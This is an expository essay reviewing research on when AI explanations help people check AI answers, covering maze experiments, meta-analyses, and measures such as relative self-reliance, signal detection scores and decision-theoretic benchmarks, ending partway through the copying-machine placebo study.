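Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help only when they make an AI's answer easier to check. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a large maze. To check this, a person would have to solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its route, she only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also have answers that are easier to check than to find. For example, it can take an extremely long time to find a way of colouring a large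 network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once.

A person who can easily check an AI's answers only has to solve the problems the AI gets wrong. Together, they can then do better than either would alone, even if the AI is weaker than the person.

Some explanations allow only a partial check. A route that crosses a wall shows that the AI has made a mistake, but there may still be another way through. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one of them doesn't show that it is the closest. The person would need to see the shortest route to each.

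Whether an explanation allows checking depends on the question as well as the format. A highlighted statement in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm an AI's answer that Einstein was born in Ulm. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects is not enough to confirm that a review is positive, because the reviewer may still have hated the film. Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation describes how the system reached its answer. For example, a proof is just as useful if the system guessed the answer and found the proof afterwards.

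Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public.

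### When checking is worth the effort

People may not bother to check an answer even when they can. Checking pays on average when:

chance of an error × chance that checking exposes it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and acting on a wrong answer costs $10. Checking is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $10 = 80 cents per answer. If it takes a dollar's worth of time, a sensible person skips it. If an explanation cuts the cost of checking to 50 cents, she checks and gains an average of 30 cents per answer.

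An explanation can also discourage checking. Suppose a check saves a user an average of $8 when the AI is wrong. If an explanation convinces her that the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, she will value a check at 40 cents and skip one that costs 50 cents. Confidence scores can help by showing her where to look. If the AI is wrong on 2% of its confident answers and 30% of its doubtful ones, a check is worth 16 cents for a confident answer and $2.40 for a doubtful one.

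The rule implies that it can be reasonable to follow a system without checking. Someone who skips the one-dollar check is complying in the wider sense, but she has good grounds. Fok and Weld would call her reliance appropriate as long as she can expect the AI to do better than she would. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. It would be odd to blame the person for following the AI on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

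When people accept a system's answer without checking it, trust is hard to distinguish from compliance, because they may be acting on a sound estimate of the odds that it is right or out of habit. The two should be easier to tell apart when the stakes rise or checking gets easier, because someone who weighs the effort of checking against the risk of error will start to check, while someone acting from habit may not.

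Even a sound estimate of the AI's error rate can go out of date. If the rate rises from 10% to 30%, a check that costs one dollar becomes worth $2.40, but a person who never checks may not notice the change. It therefore makes sense to check occasionally, even when a single check doesn't pay for itself. The loss from an error may also fall on someone else. A recruiter who wrongly rejects a good applicant may lose little, so skipping the check can make sense for her even if it harms the applicant.

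### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this account in five experiments with 731 online workers. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. The mazes were 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard).

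Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

The table shows the factor by which each change reduced the odds of accepting a wrong exit, assuming the published estimates are log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. A factor of 5.7, for instance, would cut a 50% chance to about 15%. A factor below 1 would mean that overreliance increased.

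| Change | Mazes | Odds divided by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation | Easy | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation | Hard | 5.7 | 2.4 to 16 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Hard | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13 |
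| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

Highlighted routes clearly reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, where they saved the most work. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that the highlights made no difference in the easy mazes, but the interval there is too wide to support this, running from a fivefold increase in the odds of overreliance to a ninefold decrease. They also report no direct test of whether highlights helped more in hard mazes than in easy ones, so the evidence for that prediction is weaker than the evidence that highlights helped in hard mazes.

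Written directions gave the same route as the highlights but took much longer to follow. People who saw the directions accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw no explanation. This counts against the idea that any explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer, although a list of turns is unlikely to impress people as a fluent argument might. The researchers recruited the written-directions group later and compared it with the highlight group from the first experiment, so they did not assign people to the two groups at random.

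In a third experiment, the highlight turned blue where the route went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The sample is small, and the design is hard to copy outside the laboratory, because a system that could detect where its route crossed a wall could have looked for another route.

The fourth experiment varied the size of the bonus. If participants expected the AI to be wrong a fifth of the time, as it was, a perfect check was worth 10 cents with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. At the basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts equal 30 seconds of work and less than one second. People accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was larger. But highlights also reduced overreliance in the first experiment, which had no bonus, so people must have had other reasons to want the right answer, and a few said they enjoyed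 the mazes.

Finally, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving mazes with only a suggested exit and earning less for solving them with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to measure how much people would give up for the explanation. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. These preferences match what the rule predicts, although 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

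Mazes suit this account unusually well because anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier begun two studies in which an AI answered questions about Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answer in the text. They stopped both early after seeing no sign of a large effect, and did not publish the figures. They suspect that even five paragraphs were so easy to skim that the highlights saved little effort. This explanation fits the account, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

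### Averages over many experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Explanations made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to them.

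We can't tell from an average like this whether explanations help when they make checking easier. If most of the explanations in these experiments were no use for checking, as Fok and Weld's list suggests, a few useful ones would barely change the average.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the same experiments and checked whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. When people had both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together scored 0.30 standard deviations above the better of the two alone (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they scored 0.31 below it (−0.48 to −0.11). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

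Feedback may teach people to recognize the system's bad explanations, helping them catch more errors in later checks. Participants in the maze experiments had this chance because they learned the right answers during practice. But only 24 of the results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and none of the experiments varied only the feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

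### Evidence that people can check, and text that only sounds convincing

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked people to check answers, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

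Both the paragraphs and the explanations helped people check answers faster. People given the paragraphs were about as accurate as people given the whole article, but people given the explanations caught fewer errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, and a model told to look for mistakes might have been more useful.

Evidence that is easy to read also helps. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated false claims about data as less accurate when the chatbot linked them to the steps of its analysis than when it showed its code or gave no explanation. The links to sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment may have helped for a similar reason.

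*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament. Teams first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. One question was to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI reasoned correctly except for an arithmetic error, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. A player who knows that boron is number 5 and fluorine is number 9 can see that the answer must be number 7, nitrogen.

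Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to switch appropriately away from a wrong answer. This is a correlation, as Gor and colleagues acknowledge, and AIs that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Teams gave explanations as their reason for only 4.4% of the revised answers the researchers examined. They more often relied on whether the two AIs agreed.

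The players may not always have checked the clues, either. Explanations with quotations were more likely to persuade them, but the best signs that an AI was right were that it had understood the question and reasoned coherently. A quotation makes an answer easier to check, but it can also make the answer look better supported to people who don't check it.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with this account. In the study, 218 people read six job applicants' CVs and rated how well each applicant suited a post, after seeing a system's score. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts, such as grades and English skills, had affected the score.

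The charts were meant to expose the errors. One showed English skills counting against an applicant whose CV described her as fluent. Yet people who saw the charts were no more surprised by the wrong scores than people who didn't, and their own ratings stayed closer to those scores. They also felt they understood the system better.

The rule can explain why people ignored the charts. Comparing five bars with a CV takes effort, and participants had little to gain from an accurate rating. But if people ignored the charts, the charts should have made no difference, as with the written directions in the mazes. To explain why the charts made things worse, we have to assume that they also made the scores seem more credible. The finding comes from an analysis that Hunsicker and colleagues describe as exploratory, and it covers only one kind of chart and errors in one direction.

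### When people cannot check

Some outputs are impossible to check when they are made. If a system predicts that a prisoner will reoffend, no explanation can prove it right, because the outcome also depends on things that haven't happened yet. Fok and Weld point out that two loan applicants may look identical on paper and receive the same prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. An explanation might reveal an obvious blunder, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but finding no blunder doesn't show that the prediction is right.

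Other outputs can be checked only by someone with enough knowledge or time. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention clinicians who had no time to study explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical tests. Vasconcelos also said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few explanation techniques that make checking much less work than doing the task, and that "maybe we need to build some."

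Drivers have the least time to check an explanation. "Obstacle ahead" shows a driver where to look, and looking takes far less effort than checking a route through a 50-by-50 maze. But at 120 kilometres an hour the car travels about 33 metres every second. If the obstacle is a plastic bag and she needs two seconds to find it and decide that it is harmless, the car has been braking all that time with a lorry close behind. To overrule the car sooner, she would have to see the bag before the car reacts and already know that the car brakes for such things.

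## Which measures can tell appropriate reliance from compliance

Appropriate reliance and compliance look different only when the system makes a mistake, so researchers have to compare what people do when it is right with what they do when it is wrong. Many common measures leave out that comparison, so they can show that an explanation influenced people but not whether it should have.

### Trust questionnaires

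Trust questionnaires, in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI," measure an attitude that is only a rough guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people reported relying on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the evidence behind the AI's advice reported relying on the system less. A low rating may therefore come from someone who uses the system a lot but checks it carefully.

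A trust rating also doesn't show whether the system deserves that trust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) distinguishes how trustworthy a system seems from how trustworthy it is, and a questionnaire can only measure the first. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust, because they risk nothing by trusting it.

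### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Other measures record behaviour. The agreement rate is how often a person's final answer matches the system's. The switch rate is how often she changes her first answer after seeing the advice. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how far she moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

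Suppose a driver guesses that her car needs 60 metres to stop, the system estimates 100 metres, and she settles on 80. The weight of advice is 20/40, or 0.5, whether the advice helped or hurt her accuracy. If the true distance is 95 metres, the advice cut her error from 35 metres to 15, but if it is 55 metres, the advice raised her error from 5 metres to 25. With yes-or-no answers, the weight can only be 0 or 1, so its average is the share of disagreements in which people switch to the system's answer.

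All three measures record how much advice influenced people, whether or not the advice was right. Final accuracy does depend on whether the advice was right, but it also rises when people indiscriminately accept more advice from a system that is usually right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, therefore recommend separating how often people follow advice from how well they choose which advice to follow.

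### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two ratios that separate appropriate reliance from compliance. To calculate them, researchers have people answer, see the system's advice and then answer again. They count only cases in which the advice disagrees with a person's first answer.

- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which she switched to the right answer.
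- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her answer.

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions before seeing a system's advice and gets 60 right. The system gets 70 right. They disagree on 40 questions, of which the system gets 25 right and the person 15. The table compares how she might respond to the advice alone, to an explanation that merely persuades her, and to one that helps her judge the advice.

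| | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (out of 25) | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Switches to wrong advice (out of 15) | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Agreement with the system | 76% | 84% | 84% |
| Disagreements in which she switches | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Relative AI reliance | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 60% | 40% | 73% |
| Final correct answers | 64 | 66 | 76 |

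The two explanations have the same effect on agreement and switching. But the persuasive one raises relative AI reliance by 20 points and lowers relative self-reliance by 20, while the informative one raises both. She scores above the system's 70 only with the informative explanation. With it, she correctly answers 11 of the questions the system got wrong and gets 5 wrong that it got right. With the persuasive one, those counts are 6 and 10.

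Schemmer and colleagues used the ratios in an experiment with 200 people, one of whom they later excluded. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict. The others also saw words in the review highlighted according to how much they had influenced the AI.

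Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average trust in the AI was almost the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

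Without highlights, people mostly stuck to their first answers whether the AI was right or wrong. They switched to the AI's answer 28.1% of the time when it was wrong (a self-reliance of 71.9%) and only 29.6% of the time when it was right. This makes it doubtful that the high self-reliance shows people could recognize wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues concluded.

With highlights, people switched to 38.9% of the right advice and 30.5% of the wrong advice. That gap of 8.3 points was up from 1.5 without highlights, but by a rough calculation the increase could be chance. Accuracy gives better evidence. Seeing the advice lowered people's accuracy by 1.6 points without highlights and raised it by 2.5 points with them, and the difference between these changes was statistically significant. Switching more often at random couldn't have produced this gain, because the AI was right only half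 the time and people were right slightly more often than that. The highlights seem to have helped people choose a little better, although they still got only 56.3% of the reviews right.

People who trusted the AI more accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong, so they had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. In Casolin and colleagues' experiment, explanations by example led people to accept more wrong advice. They also produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that pointed out important features. The estimates were imprecise, and the fall in relative self-reliance could be anywhere from 1% to about 25%.

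Even a good result on both ratios doesn't prove that people evaluated the advice. Suppose someone is surer of her first answers when they are right. If she keeps the answers she is sure of and gives up the others, she will switch to right advice more often than to wrong advice, even without reading the explanation. Comparing groups with and without explanations reduces this problem, since people in both groups should be equally good at judging their first answers.

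### How answering first changes behaviour

The two-step design can itself change how people respond to advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already worked on a problem may be less likely to accept a wrong answer to it. People may also become attached to their first answer, which could explain why relative AI reliance was so low in the experiment.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't begin with an independent answer. For example, an automatic braking system acts without first getting the driver's decision. Researchers can show people the advice from the start, but then they don't know what each person would have done without it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing first answers from those of people who worked without advice, though they regard this as an approximation.

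The two-step design is nevertheless standard in studies of appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it and 4 used designs that show the advice from the start (some papers did both). Sixteen measured final accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and only 8 underreliance. The review left out studies that measured nothing beyond accuracy, agreement or switching, so these figures probably overstate how careful the field as a whole is.

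Researchers also use "overreliance" for different quantities. About half the studies in the review count any wrong answer that matches wrong advice, even if the person had given that answer before seeing the advice. In the invented example, the system makes 30 errors, and the person starts with the same wrong answer on 15 of them. With the informative explanation, she switches to the system's wrong answer on 4 of the other 15. By the first definition, she over-relies on 19 of 30 errors, or 63%. By Schemmer and colleagues' definition, she over-relies on 4 of 15, or 27%. A reader comparing overreliance rates from two studies could easily conclude that one explanation was much worse when only the definition had changed.

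Twenty of the 22 studies recruited people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Good metrics can't make up for this. If participants know too little to recognize a wrong answer, a low score may reflect who was recruited more than the explanation.

### Separating discrimination from acceptance bias

Researchers can use signal detection theory to analyse experiments in which people don't give their own answer before seeing the system's. The theory assumes that each of the system's answers gives a person an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but some wrong answers make a better impression than some right ones. The person accepts every answer whose impression passes some threshold.

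Let H be the share of right answers she accepts and F the share of wrong answers she accepts. Her discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), and her acceptance bias, written c, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It is about −1 at 16%, −0.5 at 31%, 0 at 50%, 0.5 at 69% and 1 at 84%. A d′ of 0 means the user accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means leaning towards rejecting them.

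Someone who accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1 and a c of 0. A second person who accepts 84% and 50% has about the same d′, but a c of about −0.5. The second person tells right answers from wrong ones about as well as the first, but is more inclined to accept both. The formulas assume that people's impressions of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, which is often a reasonable approximation.

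They also can't be calculated when someone accepts all or none of the right answers, or all or none of the wrong ones, because z is then infinite. This often happens when each person sees only a few wrong answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, recommends adding a half to the number of answers accepted and one to the total number of answers of that kind. Someone who accepts all four right answers then gets an H of 4.5/5, or 90%.

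A combined score can rise even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations slightly raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance, but people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

d′ and c can also show whether a gain comes from better discrimination or from greater willingness to switch. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of 0.43, which indicates weak discrimination between right and wrong advice, and a c of 0.63, which indicates reluctance to switch.

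The researchers compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles the disagreement. That person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. The d′ is 0.48, barely higher, but c is −0.31. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. Berger and colleagues attribute this advantage to people who receive advice being both poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take it. On these averages, however, most of the gain comes from accepting the AI's answer more often, which raised accuracy because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

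### How much acceptance is too much

A high rate of accepting wrong answers can be sensible. The best threshold depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A person should accept an answer when:

(likelihood of her impression if the answer is right) / (likelihood if it is wrong) > (chance of a wrong answer × harm of accepting one) / (chance of a right answer × harm of rejecting one)

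Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one, and a person's d′ is 1. The right-hand side is then 1/9, and the best c is about −2.2. At that threshold, she accepts nearly all the right answers and about 95% of the wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the best c is 0, and she should accept only 31% of the wrong answers.

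*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines overreliance as using a threshold for accepting a system's output that is too lenient for the stakes. By this definition, someone with limited ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones can accept nearly everything from an accurate system without overrelying on it.

### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment that suits this kind of analysis. High-school graduates received difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a language model's answers. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

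Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before giving an answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a model wrote after the answer was known. One of these groups saw arguments only for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues published the acceptance rates. The values of d′ and c below are a recalculation from those rates.

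| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right (H) | Accepted when wrong (F) | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

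Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The first claim fits the results for one-sided arguments fairly well, since people accepted more right answers and also more wrong ones. It fits the results for traces less well, since people who saw them accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. On these figures, traces made people more willing to accept answers, but also improved their ability to tell right from wrong about as much as two-sided arguments did, with both groups judging 60.4% of the answers correctly.

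Traces also seem to have helped on problems that participants said they couldn't solve. On these problems, participants judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 58.9% with traces, and 56.7% with two-sided arguments.

The paper's own measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, shows the same pattern. It was highest without an explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with traces, 43.9% with one-sided arguments and 40.9% with two-sided ones. This measure also depends heavily on the system's error rate. If the system were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as the group without explanations, false trust would be only about 9%.

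These comparisons are all uncertain because each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in d′ between traces and no explanation would run from about −0.1 to 0.9. No kind of explanation differs clearly from no explanation in d′ or c. The paper's tables are also slightly inconsistent, with acceptance of right answers with traces listed as 75.0% in one place and 76.0% in another. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that traces help, and equally weak evidence that only two-sided arguments do.

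Traces are still a concern. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, yet they judged only 55.8% correctly in the first case, compared with 66.7% in the second. Ranking explanations by how helpful people found them would also have been misleading. Participants rated one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time, two-sided arguments 72.4% and traces 56.5%.

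Applying the same formulas to the agreement rates in Kim and colleagues' larger experiment gives a clearer picture. Without sources, explanations moved c from −0.61 to −0.86 and d′ from −0.33 to −0.17. With sources, they moved c from −0.55 to −0.79 and d′ from 0.15 to 0.10. Some d′ values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong. Explanations made people readier to agree by about the same amount with or without sources, and had no consistent effect on discrimination. Adding sources to answers without explanations raised d′ by 0.49 and hardly changed c, which is roughly what a designer would want from an explanation.

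### Comparing people with the best possible use of advice

A d′ of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how well anyone could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, compares people with an ideal decision-maker with the same information. It attributes part of their shortfall to following the system too often or too seldom, and the rest to following it in the wrong cases.

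In the invented example of 100 questions used earlier, always following the system gives 70 right answers and never following it gives 60. The baseline is the better of the two, 70. Now suppose the questions are about photographs. Of the 40 disagreements, 24 involve sharp photographs, and the system is right on 21 of them. The other 16 involve blurred ones, and the system is right on only 4. An ideal decision-maker who knows these rates follows the system on sharp photographs and the person on blurred ones, which gives 33 right answers. Adding the 45 questions that the system and the person both had right from the start gives a benchmark of 78.

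When the real person saw the advice alone, she followed it in only 16 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who could follow it only 16 times would use all 16 on sharp photographs and could expect a score of 72. The real person therefore lost 78 − 72 = 6 questions by being too reluctant to follow the advice. She actually scored 64, so she lost another 72 − 64 = 8 by following it in the wrong cases.

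| | Score | Best score at the same rate of following | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 64 | 72 | 6 | 8 |
| Persuasive explanation | 66 | 78 | 0 | 12 |
| Informative explanation | 76 | 78 | 0 | 2 |

With the persuasive explanation, she follows the advice exactly as often as she should, but she now loses more by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 8 questions, to compare experiments with different tasks and payments.

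An explanation computed from the case and the AI's answer gives an ideal decision-maker nothing new, because she already has both and can work out everything they imply. In this framework, such an explanation can only help real people use information they already had.

Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse the law-school questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations failed to improve scores because they caused overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their scores only a little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered them far more, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. People therefore needed help seeing which answers to doubt, and telling them to trust the AI less would have done little good.

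In Lai and Tan's experiment, the AI was so much better than people at detecting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would barely outperform someone who always followed it. We can therefore learn little about appropriate reliance from this task.

The framework also helps explain how two-step designs, in which people make their own prediction before seeing the AI's recommendation, affect reliance. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton compared this design with showing the recommendation at once when people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first lost less by following the AI too often or too rarely, but slightly more by following it in the wrong cases. Answering first may therefore bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them judge which advice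 to follow.

The benchmark is difficult to estimate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues' main calculations treat the outcomes in the data as if an ideal decision-maker could have known them from the case, which makes the benchmark too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss. They checked their conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases. The framework also doesn't show whether a person chose the wrong cases because she misjudged the AI or because she misjudged herself.

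### Changing the system and watching what people do

A person can have the right amount of trust for the wrong reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a well-funded company that builds both a good model and an attractive interface. If users trust the model because of the interface, their trust happens to match its quality, but it would stay the same if the model got worse. The paper calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and proposes a test in three steps:

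1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for instance by making its predictions worse.
3. Measure trust again.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* proposes changing how trustworthy a system is and treating the size of the resulting change in trust as an indication of how much of the trust was warranted. To test explanations this way, researchers could give people either a good or a bad system, each with or without explanations. Suppose people without explanations follow the good system 70% of the time and the bad one 65% of the time. If explanations raise these figures to 80% and 75%, they have increased reliance without making it more sensitive to quality. If the figures become 80% and 45%, people are using something in the explanations to tell the two systems apart.

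People need some way to notice a change in the system's quality. If they get no feedback, and the explanations look equally good when the system is wrong, their trust may not change even if they are trying to judge the system. The experiment has then shown that the explanations hide the system's quality, and it would be unfair to conclude that the users were careless.

People can also adjust their trust in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Schoeffer and colleagues describe work by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. These people would pass the causal test because their reliance responded to quality, but they still didn't use either kind of agent well. Researchers therefore also need to measure what people do when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

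Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two are different concepts. A typical study changes how good a system is and counts how often people follow it. Researchers may report that count as trust in one paper and as reliance in another. If reliance falls when the system gets worse, people may have lost trust in it, or they may trust it as much as before but have spotted more errors. Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving people a trust questionnaire before and after the change and recording which advice they accept.

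Benk and Sokol also argue that Guo and colleagues' benchmark works only for decisions whose options, outcomes and goals are already settled. In their example, an AI correctly tells a hiker that the left path is shorter, but that path has no trees to shelter her from a thunderstorm, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Measuring whether she was right to accept the AI's answer would not show whether she needed the shortest path. This limit is serious for open-ended advice from language models, but it matters less for deciding whether a hotel review is fake or whether the object in front of a braking car is a plastic bag.

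When a system gets worse and someone fails to respond, none of these measures can show whether the cause is blanket trust, habit or deference. To tell these causes apart, researchers need other comparisons, such as replacing the explanation with an empty one or following people over repeated use.

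## Whether the content of an explanation matters or only its presence

Suppose a car brakes and says, "I am braking because I need to slow down." This has the form of a reason but gives the driver no new information. Psychologists call it a placebic explanation, by analogy with the sugar pill in a drug trial. If the driver accepts the braking more readily than she would with no explanation, and just as readily as she would after hearing "obstacle ahead", then the information about the obstacle makes no difference to her acceptance.

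Most experiments on explanations have no placebo group, which would be given an empty explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for instance, written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The reasoning in them may have caused the increase, or people may simply have liked being given some. Separating the two requires three groups, given no explanation, an empty one, or a real one. Comparing the first two groups measures the effect of presence, and comparing the last two measures the effect of content.

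Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that researchers should use empty explanations as their baseline. In their example, a program that teaches chess recommended a move and gave some players the explanation "This move is the most advantageous," which they already knew because the program recommends the best move. It gave others the explanation that the move "forks the king and rook with your pawn," a tactic they could use in later games.

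### The copying-machine experiment

The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). A researcher approached 120 people about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if more. The table shows how many people agreed, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

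| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

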